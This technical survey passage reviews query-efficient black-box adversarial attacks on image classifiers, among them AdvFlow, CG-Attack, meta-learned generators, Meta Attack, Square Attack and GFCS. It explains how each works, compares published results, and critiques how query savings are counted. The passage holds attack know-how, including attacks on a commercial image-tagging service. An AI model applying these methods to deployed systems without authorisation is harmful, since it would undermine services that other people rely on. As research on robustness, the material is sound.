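NAttack fits a new distribution to every image, although perturbations that fool a classifier on different images often share features. An attacker can use these shared features by training a model once on many images and reusing it for each new attack. Several such methods use a normalizing flow, a network that turns simple noise into samples from a complicated distribution. They differ in whether the flow learns clean images or perturbations, and in what the attacker adjusts using queries to the target model.

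### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network f with a density that is easy to compute. It turns Gaussian noise z into a sample x = f(z), and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of x:

p(x) = p(z) / |det J|

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of f at z, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around z. For example, f(z) = 2z spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density halves.

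For an arbitrary network with d inputs, computing the determinant takes a number of steps proportional to d³. Flows therefore use layers whose determinant is simple. A layer of Real NVP, a common design, splits z into two halves and computes

x₁ = z₁ · exp(s₁(z₂)) + t₁(z₂)

x₂ = z₂ · exp(s₂(x₁)) + t₂(x₁)

where s₁, s₂, t₁ and t₂ are ordinary networks. To invert the layer, subtract t₂(x₁) from x₂ and divide by exp(s₂(x₁)), which gives z₂, then recover z₁ in the same way. The determinant is the exponential of the sum of all the outputs of s₁ and s₂. Training adjusts these networks to maximise the average of log p(x) over a set of examples.

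Because f is invertible, the latent vector has as many values as the output, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Unlike the decoders of AutoZOOM and TREMBA, a flow therefore does not shrink the search space. It can save queries only by concentrating the samples in useful directions.

### AdvFlow: searching near the clean image

*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) trains a flow only on clean images, without a surrogate model. The attack is NAttack with the flow in place of the tanh mapping. The mean starts at the latent vector of the clean image, z₀ = f⁻¹(x₀). The flow turns each sample z into an image f(z), which the attack clips and submits as before.

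The flow outputs the adversarial image itself, not a perturbation. Because training uses no classifier, the same flow can be used to attack any target model that handles similar images. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the flow on the same images as the target models, but report almost the same results with separate training sets.

A short lemma describes the perturbations that the flow produces. It applies the earlier approximation for nonlinear decoders to a small change δ_z in the latent vector:

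δ = f(z₀ + δ_z) − x₀ ≈ J δ_z

If δ_z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then δ is approximately Gaussian with covariance σ²JJᵀ. For example, two pixels might change by δ₁ = a and δ₂ = 0.8a + 0.6b, where a and b are independent noise values with the same standard deviation. These changes have a correlation of 0.8, so the pixels tend to brighten and darken together.

NAttack's tanh mapping treats each value separately, so its J is diagonal, with entries 2x(1 − x), and the noise in different pixels is independent. (The proof in *AdvFlow* assigns these entries to the inverse mapping, whose derivatives are actually their reciprocals, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this.)

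NAttack could reach any single image that AdvFlow finds, because only the noise around NAttack's mean is independent, and the mean can take any pattern. Dolatabadi and colleagues' conclusion that NAttack cannot generate AdvFlow's perturbations is therefore too strong. AdvFlow does search differently, sampling mostly along directions in which clean images vary. This saves queries if the target's gradient also lies in those directions.

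The experiments suggest that it does for adversarially trained classifiers but not for ordinary ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on Wide-ResNet-32 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They used ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) in the L∞ norm and a limit of 10,000 queries. "Free" and "fast" training are two forms of adversarial training that need less computation. The mean query counts cover only images on which all four attacks in the comparison succeeded.

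| Target model | NAttack: success | NAttack: mean queries | AdvFlow: success | AdvFlow: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 100% | 238 | 99.4% | 949 |
| CIFAR-10, free adversarial training | 39.0% | 875 | 41.2% | 422 |
| CIFAR-10, fast adversarial training | 36.9% | 973 | 40.2% | 437 |
| SVHN, undefended | 98.8% | 409 | 90.3% | 1,572 |
| SVHN, free adversarial training | 50.3% | 903 | 50.8% | 693 |
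| SVHN, fast adversarial training | 35.4% | 1,243 | 41.5% | 526 |

AdvFlow needed about four times as many queries as NAttack on the undefended classifiers, but fewer on the defended ones, where its success rate was also up to 6 percentage points higher. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that AdvFlow changes higher-level features of an image, and that defended and undefended classifiers rely on different features. A flow trained on clean images may also tend not to produce the noise-like changes that fool an ordinary classifier. The diffusion-based search described earlier had a similar weakness.

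AdvFlow's median was 200 queries on all the defended models. AdvFlow and NAttack were checked for success only every 200 queries, so this median shows only that AdvFlow had succeeded on at least half of the images by the first check.

AdvFlow was mainly designed to evade detectors, which are programs that try to recognise adversarial images before the classifier processes them. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested three detectors on CIFAR-10 and measured how often each ranked an adversarial image as more suspicious than a harmless one; guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored 79%, 98% and 98% on NAttack's images, and 58%, 67% and 67% on AdvFlow's. On SVHN the differences were much smaller, and one detector did slightly better against AdvFlow than against NAttack.

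A flow with random weights gave scores of 84%, 99.5% and 99.4% on CIFAR-10, worse for the attacker than NAttack's. Its noise is also correlated, because even an untrained flow mixes pixel values. To evade detection, AdvFlow therefore needs a flow that has learned what clean images look like, and the correlation in the lemma does not explain its success.

### A flow that learns perturbations

AdvFlow's flow contains no information about what fools a classifier. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, train a flow on perturbations instead, using surrogate models. Their attack, CG-Attack, is based on c-Glow, a conditional flow, which means that its layers also receive the clean image x. For each image, the flow therefore defines a different distribution of perturbations:

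δ = g(z; x, φ), with z = μ + σ · z₀

Here z₀ is standard Gaussian noise, φ denotes the network's weights, and μ and σ are the mean and width of the Gaussian that enters the network.

The usual way to train such a flow is to collect many successful perturbations and maximise their likelihood. Generating enough of them is slow, so Feng and colleagues define the distribution they want directly from the surrogate's loss:

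P(δ|x) ∝ exp(−λ · L(δ, x))

for perturbations within the bound, and zero outside it. L is the margin loss, cut off at zero. All successful perturbations have a loss of zero and are therefore equally likely, while the rest become less likely the further they are from success. For example, a perturbation with λL = 3 is about 5% as likely as a successful one.

Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the flow's distribution Q differs from P:

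E_P[log P(δ|x) − log Q(δ|x)]

The divergence is large when Q gives little probability to perturbations that succeed, so minimizing it favors a flow that covers all of them instead of shrinking to a single point.

Training draws perturbations, computes the surrogate's loss L for each, and weights each perturbation by exp(−λL)/Q(δ|x). The weight corrects for the flow drawing some perturbations more often than P would. The update also needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the perturbation, so the attacker must be able to differentiate the surrogate.

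The attack transfers only the network's weights φ to the target model. It starts μ at the surrogate's value and σ at 1, then adjusts both by querying the target with CMA-ES, which also adapts the shape of its Gaussian. Feng and colleagues assume that flows trained on different classifiers have similar weights φ and differ mostly in μ and σ. Refitting the whole network to each target would take far more queries.

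The flow produces only the low-frequency part of the perturbation, which reduces the search space. An inverse cosine transform then expands that part to full size by adding up smooth wave patterns.

### What the conditional flow saves

Feng and colleagues tested CG-Attack on four CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 0.03125 and four ImageNet classifiers with ε = 0.05. They used 1,000 images from each dataset, but the ImageNet images came from ten classes. For each target model, the other three classifiers served as surrogates. The budget was 10,000 queries, and the means cover successful attacks only. The table gives the ranges over the four target models for untargeted attacks. It includes SignHunter for comparison, which searches for the signs of the gradient and needs no surrogate or training.

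| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: mean queries | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAttack | 99.6–100% | 676–902 | 90.9–95.6% | 875–1,362 |
| AdvFlow | 97.2–100% | 841–1,079 | 95.5–99.3% | 695–1,023 |
| TREMBA | 90.9–97.9% | 82–126 | 96.7–100% | 196–332 |
| SignHunter | 93.3–100% | 135–244 | 100% | 219–316 |
| CG-Attack | 99.9–100% | 30–82 | 97.3–100% | 77–210 |

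CG-Attack's median on CIFAR-10 was one query for all four models, so at least half of its successes were pure transfer. The other successes took many more queries. On the ResNet, they averaged at least 162, which raised the overall mean to 82.

Targeted attacks are a better test of the search itself. With "airplane" as the target class on CIFAR-10, CG-Attack succeeded on 98.8% to 100% of images, with means of 651 to 861 queries and medians of 421 to 621. TREMBA averaged 1,082 to 1,332 queries and SignHunter 827 to 1,432. On the DenseNet, CG-Attack averaged only 5% fewer queries than SignHunter (787 against 827).

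On adversarially trained models, a flow trained on ordinary surrogates was only slightly more successful than SignHunter. It succeeded on 58.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 63.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 58.1% and 60.1% for SignHunter. Training the flow on an adversarially trained surrogate raised its success rates to 64.3% and 72.1%, using an average of 606 and 1,305 queries. AdvFlow succeeded on 36.8% and 32.7%, more than NAttack's 26.1% and 29.7%.

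Feng and colleagues designed the partial transfer for cases where the surrogates and the target differ, so they also tested it with surrogates and targets trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10. CG-Attack averaged 61 to 128 queries when both halves contained all ten classes, and 104 to 137 when each half contained a different five classes. In the second case, its success rate stayed above 98%, while TREMBA averaged 168 to 226 queries and succeeded on 91% to 95% of images.

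However, CG-Attack lost most of its advantage over SignHunter when the surrogates were trained on none of the target's classes. SignHunter needed 1.7 to 5.4 times as many queries as CG-Attack with shared training data, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many with separate classes. The flow still gave a usable attack with separate classes, but it saved few queries compared with SignHunter, which required no preparation.

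### Each image as a task

CG-Attack's flow stays fixed during the attack. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead update their generator for every new image, partly using the target model's outputs from earlier attacks. They use meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one in a few more steps. Here, each task is to fool a classifier on one image.

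The generator is again a c-Glow. Yin and colleagues first fit it to perturbations that PGD finds on a single surrogate, which is ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They then train it with Reptile, a simple meta-learning algorithm. In each round, the algorithm takes 16 images and makes a separate copy of the generator's weights φ for each. It adjusts each copy with four steps of Adam on the surrogate's margin loss, which gives weights φ₁, …, φ₁₆. Finally, it moves the original weights a small fraction β of the way towards the average of the copies:

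φ ← φ + β · mean(φ_i − φ)

For example, if φ is a single number, 1.0, and the copies for two images move to 1.4 and 1.2, then with β = 0.1 the new value is 1.03. Repeating this over many images produces weights from which a few steps are enough for most images.

The attacker cannot differentiate the target model, so its answers reach the generator through the surrogate. For each new image, the attack proceeds as follows:

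1. Fine-tune the surrogate's last three layers to reproduce the target's recorded answers to earlier clean and adversarial images, and to the new clean image.
2. Fine-tune the generator on the new image, using the updated surrogate.
3. Draw a perturbation from the generator and pass it to an ordinary query-based attack as its starting point. An attack that searches with a distribution can start from the generator's whole distribution instead.

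Getting the target model's output for the new clean image takes one query. The published counts appear to omit this query, because the reported median is often 1 and testing a perturbed image already takes one.

Yin and colleagues combined the generator with six attacks, again with a budget of 10,000 queries and nearly the same bounds (0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet). The table shows how the generator affected Square Attack, the random search over square patches. Each range covers the mean query counts for four target models. The success rate was at least 99% in every case.

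| Setting | Square Attack alone | Started from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 166–342 | 30–58 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 400–827 | 55–142 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 73–211 | 25–124 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,098–1,789 | 784–1,455 |

On CIFAR-10, the generator cut the number of queries by a factor of at least 4.7, even for targeted attacks. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, it cut them by only 19% to 32%. The ImageNet set-up was also favourable, because the generator learned from training images of the same ten classes as the attacked images. AutoZOOM's autoencoder had the same advantage.

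The generator also helped against classifiers whose classes were not in its training data. After training on CIFAR-10, it reduced Square Attack's mean query counts from 104–214 to 48–93 on four classifiers for CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes.

Yin and colleagues combined their generator with CG-Attack and compared the combination with TREMBA and AdvFlow. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the combination succeeded on 79.8% to 98.0% of images, TREMBA on 13.3% to 91.1% and AdvFlow on 61.4% to 83.8%. Little of this lead comes from the meta-learned generator. CG-Attack alone succeeded on 77.8% to 96.9% of the images, and adding the generator changed its mean number of queries by no more than 3%. TREMBA had one surrogate in this test, whereas Huang and Zhang used four.

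### How much the meta-learning contributes

The share of images on which the first query succeeds shows what each stage of training adds. These are results for untargeted attacks on two ImageNet classifiers:

| Generator | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow fitted to PGD perturbations | 35.2% | 46.1% |
| After meta-training on the surrogate's loss | 56.8% | 70.0% |
| Also fine-tuned on each new image | 57.9% | 70.4% |
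| Also using the target's earlier answers | 60.1% | 71.3% |

Meta-training brought the largest gain, more than 20 percentage points on each model, but it both replaced likelihood with the surrogate's margin loss and introduced the Reptile update. Yin and colleagues did not test a generator trained on the margin loss without Reptile, as TREMBA's is, so the meta-learning itself may have contributed little. Adapting the generator to each image, which meta-learning is meant to make faster, added at most about one percentage point.

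The target's earlier answers also helped only slightly. On ResNet-18, Square Attack needed a mean of 73 queries alone, 49 with the plain flow, 35 with the fine-tuned generator and a fixed surrogate, and 32 when the surrogate was updated with those answers. The answers therefore account for about 9% of the total saving on both ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

Training on many images seems to prevent the generator from fitting the surrogate too closely. Against the surrogate itself, PGD perturbations succeeded on 100% of images and the generator's on 74%. Against ResNet-18, a different network, PGD's success rate dropped to 35.5% and the generator's only to 56.8%.

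The generator's effect on attacks against defended models depended on the defence. One ImageNet classifier compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, which can remove fine noise. Against this classifier, the generator raised CG-Attack's success rate from 39% to 91.7% and reduced its mean number of queries from 2,228 to 181. Against two adversarially trained classifiers, the generator did not change Square Attack's success rate and reduced its mean number of queries by only 8% and 17%.

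The NES baseline in these tests looks wrong. Yin and colleagues report that NES succeeded on 13.2% of images with a mean of 5,682.1 queries against the JPEG defence. Feng and colleagues report the same two numbers for NES against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, so at least one pair is probably a copying error. CG-Attack's improvement does not depend on this baseline.

Both groups also attacked Imagga, a commercial image-tagging service trained on an unknown dataset. The attacks had to remove an image's top three labels within 500 queries. Feng and colleagues tested 20 images. CG-Attack succeeded on 17, with a mean of 76 queries, and TREMBA succeeded on 13, with a mean of 87. Yin and colleagues tested 100 images. CG-Attack succeeded on 74%, with a mean of 34 queries, and the generator raised its success rate to 81% and lowered the mean to 21. The generator raised SignHunter's success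 rate much more, from 51% to 82%.

### Learning to predict gradients

An earlier method, Meta Attack, learns gradients instead of perturbations. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, run 10,000 images through several classifiers and record the gradient of the margin loss for each image. They use Reptile to train a network to predict the gradient from the image. Each Reptile task is a classifier, not an image, so the training prepares the network to adapt to a new target model.

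In most steps, the attack uses the predicted gradient instead of an estimated one and makes only one query, to test the new image. Every fifth step on CIFAR-10, and every third on tiny-ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), it uses ZOO's method to estimate the target's gradient at the 500 coordinates where the last gradient was largest, then fine-tunes the network on the results. This takes two queries per coordinate, or 1,000 in total, compared with 6,144 for a full gradient on CIFAR-10.

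Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the queries. The untargeted attack averaged 1,583 queries against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, enough for only one or two rounds of fine-tuning, and succeeded on 94% of images. On tiny-ImageNet, it averaged 3,278 queries against VGG19 and 3,268 against ResNet34, and succeeded on 99% of images for both. AutoZOOM succeeded on every image in the same tests but needed 3,112, 8,904 and 9,770 queries, respectively.

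Du and colleagues set no fixed bound on the size of the perturbations and instead report their mean L2 norm. On CIFAR-10, Meta Attack needed half as many queries as AutoZOOM, but it failed more often and its mean norm was higher (0.34 compared with 0.28). The trade-off was worse in targeted attacks on tiny-ImageNet. Meta Attack needed less than a quarter of AutoZOOM's queries, but it succeeded on only 54% of images for each of the two target models, while AutoZOOM succeeded on 87% and 95%.

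The predictions are fairly accurate. On tiny-ImageNet with ResNet34, their cosine similarity with the true gradient averaged 0.36 in untargeted attacks, so they captured about 13% of the gradient's squared length. By the earlier formula, an attacker would need about 1,800 random directions per step to capture as much in an image of 12,288 values. In targeted attacks the similarity was only 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the squared length.

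How much the training contributes is less clear. In a test on MNIST, the trained network needed a mean of 1,103 queries and succeeded on every image. A network with random weights needed 1,721 and still succeeded on 91%, because the fine-tuning during the attack taught it enough. A network trained on the gradients of only one classifier needed 1,899, more than the untrained one. The benefit thus seems to depend on training with several classifiers. (The main results give 749 queries for the same attack on MNIST, and Du and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

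The network can work on a dataset it was not trained on. When trained on CIFAR-10 and used against VGG19 on tiny-ImageNet, it needed 3,624 queries, only 11% more than the network trained on tiny-ImageNet, with the same success rate.

Later measurements of Meta Attack differ widely. For untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18 with ε = 0.05, Feng and colleagues report a mean of 335 queries and Yin and colleagues report 3,303, although the two teams used the same budget and share three members. Different fine-tuning settings could explain the gap, since estimating 500 values even once takes more than 335 queries. Neither figure is reliable enough to rank Meta Attack against the other attacks.

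### One attempt per image

The attacks described so far query the target model until they succeed. In *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, Moraffah and Liu (2024) instead query the target in advance and train a generator on its outputs. The attacker then submits a single adversarial image for each photograph.

The generator G(z, y) takes noise z and a class y and outputs a whole image. As in AdvGAN, it trains against a discriminator and a local copy of the target model, which learns from the target's answers to the generated images. Other terms in the loss shape the distribution in three ways:

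- The images should belong to the requested class y.
- They should lie close to the decision boundary, so that another class is almost as probable.
- The most probable other class should vary from image to image, so that the generator covers the boundaries with all the other classes.

To attack a photograph x₀, the attacker looks for the latent vector whose image is closest to it:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z, y) − x₀‖

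An untargeted attack does this for every wrong class y and keeps the nearest image, while a targeted attack uses only the chosen class. The attack fails if the resulting image lies outside the permitted bound. This search requires computation but no queries.

When class probabilities were available during training, untargeted attacks succeeded on 89.8% to 92.3% of images for three CIFAR-10 classifiers and on 99.0% and 99.7% for two CIFAR-100 classifiers. Targeted attacks succeeded on 55.0% to 63.5%. When the target returned only labels, most success rates fell by at most a few percentage points, but the targeted rate on one CIFAR-10 model fell by 8 points.

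These success rates are hard to compare with those of the other attacks because the paper's main text gives no value for the bound. The bound matters especially here because a generator of this kind rarely reproduces a given photograph exactly, so its nearest image may differ from the original by more than the limits of about 0.03 used in most CIFAR-10 tests.

The results tables list one "step" per attack, which means one iteration of the attack rather than one query. Training used up to a million queries to the target model, so the method suits an attacker with very many images to attack. With half a million queries, it still did better than the strongest competing method tested, another generative approach, did with a million.

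The boundary term contributed most. On a CIFAR-10 VGG-16, a generator trained only to produce realistic images of the right class succeeded on 62.2% of images. Adding adversarial examples to its training data raised this to 67.9%, the boundary term to 86.4% and the variety term to 92.3%. A PGD attack on a classifier trained with the generator's images succeeded on 73.9%, so the generator was more useful for producing adversarial images than for producing training data for a surrogate. But it learns the boundaries from one target's outputs, so attacking a different model requires new training and another set of queries, which the flows of AdvFlow and CG-Attack do not need.

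## How query savings are counted and compared

P-RGF, an attack that biases random directions towards a surrogate's gradient, needs 452, 62 or 16 queries to fool ResNet-50, depending on the statistic and the settings. Cheng and colleagues, who developed the attack, reported a mean of 452. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) reports a median of 62, which fell to 16 with the settings of a later attack. All three results used ResNet-152 as the surrogate and the same formula for the L2 bound, with success rates of at least 99.6%. Many of the savings reported for learned attacks are smaller than this 28-fold range.

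### Failures, means and medians

Averaging queries over successful attempts alone favours an attack that fails often, because the difficult images it fails on, which take the most queries, are left out of its average. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) counts queries this way, as do Feng and colleagues in their tests of CG-Attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues average only over images on which every compared attack succeeded, which makes the comparison fair but also leaves out the hardest images.

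Huang and Zhang correct for failures when they compare TREMBA with its rivals. Let s be an attack's success rate, q its mean number of queries over successes, Q the query budget, and s_max the highest success rate of any attack in the comparison. Their adjusted average is

q* = ((s_max − s)·Q + s·q) / s_max

If an attack fools fewer images than the most successful attack, the formula counts the full query budget for each image in the shortfall. A stricter rule counts the full budget for every failure, which gives a mean of s·q + (1 − s)·Q queries over all images, where s is the success rate, q is the mean number of queries per success, and Q is the budget. An attacker who pays for queries may care more about the average number of queries per fooled image, including those spent on failures, which is the stricter rule's mean divided by s.

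The table applies all four rules to the targeted attacks on VGG19, with a budget of 50,000 queries. Huang and Zhang published the success rates and adjusted averages, and the other columns are calculated from these.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Adjusted average | Every failure charged | Queries per fooled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM | 25.80% | 12,600 | 40,195 | 40,300 | 156,000 |
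| NES | 94.86% | 10,800 | 12,283 | 12,900 | 13,600 |
| P-RGF from a transferred perturbation | 98.06% | 2,060 | 2,262 | 2,990 | 3,050 |
| TREMBA | 98.47% | 853 | 853 | 1,600 | 1,630 |

AutoZOOM needs 15, 25, 47 or 96 times as many queries as TREMBA, depending on how queries are counted. If only successful attacks are counted, AutoZOOM looks almost as efficient as NES, even though NES fooled more than three times as many images.

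The adjusted average equals (strict mean − (1 − s_max)·Q) / s_max, so it always ranks attacks in the same order as the strict mean. But the subtraction exaggerates the lead of the best attacks. TREMBA's failures account for 765 of its 1,605 queries under the strict rule, and the adjusted average excludes them. An attack's adjusted average also depends on the other attacks in the comparison. If one of them had fooled every image, TREMBA's figure would have been 1,605 instead of 853.

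Counting a failed attack as using the full query budget is only a convention, since an attack that failed after 50,000 queries might have succeeded with a few more or never. Doubling the budget would also double the count for each remaining failure, so averages that include failures are comparable only if the budgets match.

Lord and colleagues report median query counts and no means, because a few images that need very many queries can dominate a mean. But a median can hide failures. Their attack follows a surrogate's gradient and switches to a second method when the gradient stops helping. In a test without the second method, the success rate on VGG-16 fell from 99.9% to 58.6%, but the median stayed at 6 queries. Failures show up in the median only when they reach half of the images. On Inception-v3, the attack without the second method fooled 38% of images, so the median attack was a failure.

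The median number of queries describes a typical image, while the mean determines the total for a large batch. The two can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, CG-Attack has a median of 1 query and means of up to 82. A curve of the success rate against the number of queries gives more information than either. Huang and Zhang plot one, as do Lord and colleagues.

Low medians also depend on how many queries an attack makes per step. Lord and colleagues ran P-RGF with the settings of a later attack, ODS-RGF, which has medians of 44, 33 and 77 queries on three networks. All are multiples of 11, which fits ten samples per step plus one query to test the new image. An attack with 50 samples per step could not have a median of 33 unless it fooled the network on most images before completing a step.

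### AutoZOOM's conflicting results

In targeted attacks on ImageNet, AutoZOOM with the autoencoder succeeded on every image with a mean of 13,525 queries, according to Tu and colleagues. Huang and Zhang report a success rate of 25.80% and 40,195 queries for VGG19. Most of the gap in queries comes from the charge for failures. Solving the adjusted average for the mean over successes gives

q = (s_max·q* − (s_max − s)·Q) / s

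= (0.9847 · 40,195 − 0.7267 · 50,000) / 0.2580

= (39,580 − 36,335) / 0.2580 ≈ 12,600

The same calculation gives 11,900 to 12,200 for the other three target models. These means are close to 13,525, but partly by coincidence, because they cover only the quarter to a third of images on which AutoZOOM succeeded, which were probably the easiest, while the original mean covers all images. The main difference between the results is the success rate, and the two experiments differ in several ways that could have lowered it.

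The smaller budget explains at most about a third of the fall. Tu and colleagues allowed 200,000 queries per image, while Huang and Zhang allowed 50,000. The original 50 attacks used about 676,000 queries in total, so at most 13 of them could have needed more than 50,000, and at least 37 (74%) would have succeeded within the smaller budget.

The perturbation bound probably matters most. Tu and colleagues set no bound, whereas Huang and Zhang required every pixel value to stay within 0.03125 of the original. AutoZOOM's objective penalises the total squared change, which does not prevent large changes to individual pixels. When Huang and Zhang loosened the bound to 0.05, AutoZOOM's success rate rose to 51.04% on VGG19 and reached 52% to 60% on the other models. AutoZOOM also did much better in Du and colleagues' targeted tests on tiny-ImageNet, which had no fixed bound.

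The choice of target models is a less likely cause. Tu and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, which Huang and Zhang did not test, but AutoZOOM's success rate was low on all four models that Huang and Zhang did test, between 26% and 32%. Zheng and colleagues found VGG-19 and ResNet-50 easier to fool than Inception-v3 in untargeted attacks, so the change of targets may have helped AutoZOOM.

Huang and Zhang also removed AutoZOOM's rule for choosing the number of directions, which uses one per step until the first success, and gave every attack 20 samples per step. A budget of 50,000 queries then allows about 2,500 steps, whereas the original attack took nearly 6,800 steps on average to succeed. By the earlier calculation for Adam, 20 directions make each step about √20, or 4.5, times as productive but use ten times as many queries, so progress per query falls by more than half.

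However, their own test of the sample size suggests the opposite. In untargeted attacks on DenseNet121, AutoZOOM's success rate rose from 90.9% with 10 samples per step to 97.3% with 50. They did not test single directions, and the best learning rate probably depends on the sample size, so the effect of this change is unclear.

The original autoencoder had also trained on the attacked classes, whereas Huang and Zhang drew their test images at random from the whole validation set. Their result is the better guide to how AutoZOOM performs under a strict L∞ bound, which it was not designed for. The original result shows what AutoZOOM can do when the attacker accepts more distortion.

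### When training queries pay for themselves

If an attacker trains a model by querying the target, the average cost per image includes a share of the training queries. Let T be the number of training queries and Δ the number of queries that training saves on each later image. Training pays for itself after

N = T / Δ

images. In an invented example, a generator takes 200,000 training queries and cuts the cost of each attack from 500 queries to 100. The attacker breaks even after 200,000/400 = 500 images. A new target model that requires new training also requires another 500 images.

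T is zero for AutoZOOM's autoencoder, TREMBA, AdvFlow and CG-Attack because their training does not query the target. Any saving in queries therefore counts from the first image, although training still requires data and computing time.

The generator that Moraffah and Liu train is at the other extreme. It uses up to a million queries in training and then one per attack. Square Attack, which needs no training, averaged 166 to 342 queries per image in the untargeted CIFAR-10 tests by Yin and colleagues. With a million training queries, the generator would have to attack about 2,900 to 6,100 images before it used fewer queries in total than Square Attack. This estimate favors the generator because it leaves out the generator's lower success rate.

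NAttack's regression network, which predicts a starting mean for each image, needs successful attacks as training data. Suppose that the attacker runs NAttack against the target on m training images at c queries each, and that the network then saves a share r of the queries on each new image. The break-even point is

N = m·c / (r·c) = m / r

The break-even point doesn't depend on the number of queries in a single attack. In tests by Li and colleagues, the predicted mean cut the average time of a successful attack by 32%. If it cut the number of queries by the same share, the attacker would have to attack about 3.1 new images for every training image to break even. With 10,000 training images, a number chosen only for illustration, that is about 31,000 new images.

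This estimate leaves out the higher success rate that came with the predicted mean. Each avoided failure saves a full query budget, so the break-even point would come sooner if these savings were counted. An attacker could also collect the training pairs from a surrogate without querying the target, but the predicted means would then have to transfer to the target.

The same formula applies to LeBA, an attack that trains its surrogate on the target model's outputs. Lord and colleagues trained the surrogate on 1,000 images and tested the attack on 2,000 others. On VGG-16, training lowered the median from 30 queries to 8, a saving of 73%, but the median of 8 excludes the queries used in training. If the mean fell by the same share, the queries saved would equal those used in training after about 1,400 images.

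Tuning an attack can also use queries. Lord and colleagues chose the step length of their own attack by trying several values on a separate set of images against the same target networks. An attacker would have to make similar queries or hope that settings from another model work just as well.

### Square Attack: no surrogate and no training

Square Attack is the most important simple rival, because it needs neither a surrogate nor training. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 attacks, describe how it works. Under an L∞ bound, it begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of a stripe changed by +ε or −ε at random. It then repeats three steps:

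1. Choose a square at a random position and redraw its colour changes, again as +ε or −ε.
2. Query the target model with the result.
3. Keep the new square if the loss falls, and discard it otherwise.

Each step takes one query and estimates no gradient. The attack still relies on prior knowledge about classifiers, but its designers built this in by hand, whereas a generator has to learn that kind of knowledge. Lord and colleagues point out that the designers chose stripes and squares because such patterns tend to fool convolutional networks.

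In untargeted attacks at ε = 0.05, Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image with a mean of 73 queries, and Inception-v3 on 99.7% of images with a mean of 197. Mahmood and Rathbun compared the ResNet-50 result with TREMBA's mean of 27 queries on ResNet-34. At $2.40 per thousand predictions, the price Ilyas and colleagues found, the 46-query difference comes to about 11 cents per image. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that training a generator saves little money on easy attacks.

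TREMBA's lead is larger in targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. Huang and Zhang also compared it with CombOpt, another attack without a surrogate, which decides for each block of pixels whether to add or subtract ε. At ε = 0.03125, CombOpt needed 499 to 569 queries for untargeted attacks, 2.7 to 8.6 times as many as TREMBA. For targeted attacks, it needed 6,970 to 9,767 queries, 6.2 to 11.5 times as many as TREMBA.

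Square Attack's targeted results are closer to TREMBA's. At ε = 0.05, TREMBA needed 224 to 443 queries on four ImageNet models when it had four surrogates. Yin and colleagues report 1,098 to 1,789 queries for Square Attack at the same bound, on different models. In their tests, TREMBA had only one surrogate and failed much more often than Square Attack. A generator with poorly chosen surrogates can therefore do worse than an attack that uses none.

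### Using the surrogate's gradient directly

A surrogate can guide an attack without a generator. P-RGF builds each search direction from the surrogate's gradient and random noise:

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and w is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. Every direction equals v when λ = 1, while at λ = 1/d the directions are on average no more aligned with v than purely random ones. The best λ depends on how well the surrogate's gradient matches the target's, and P-RGF has to estimate that match from queries.

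Lord and colleagues argue that most attacks of this kind trust the surrogate too little. Their own attack, GFCS, short for "gradient first, coimage second", works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of a surrogate's margin at the current image and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the image a fixed distance in that direction, push it back inside the bound, and query the target. If the target's margin does not improve, try the opposite direction.
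3. If no surrogate's gradient helps, give each class a random weight between −1 and 1 and use the gradient of the surrogate's weighted class scores. Repeat with new weights until a step succeeds, then return to the first step.

The coimage is the space of directions that the third step can produce. It has at most one dimension per class, so at most 1,000 for ImageNet, while an Inception-v3 image has 268,203. By the earlier break-even rule, searching the coimage helps if it contains more than 0.37% of the squared length of the target's gradient.

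Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images per network, with a limit of 10,000 queries and an L2 bound of √(0.001·d). The table gives the median number of queries when ResNet-152 is the only surrogate. SimBA-ODS uses only the third step of GFCS. Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 95% of images.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
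| P-RGF, original settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, settings of ODS-RGF | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| SimBA-ODS, step length 0.2 | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS, step length 2 | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| LeBA | 8 | no result | 27 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

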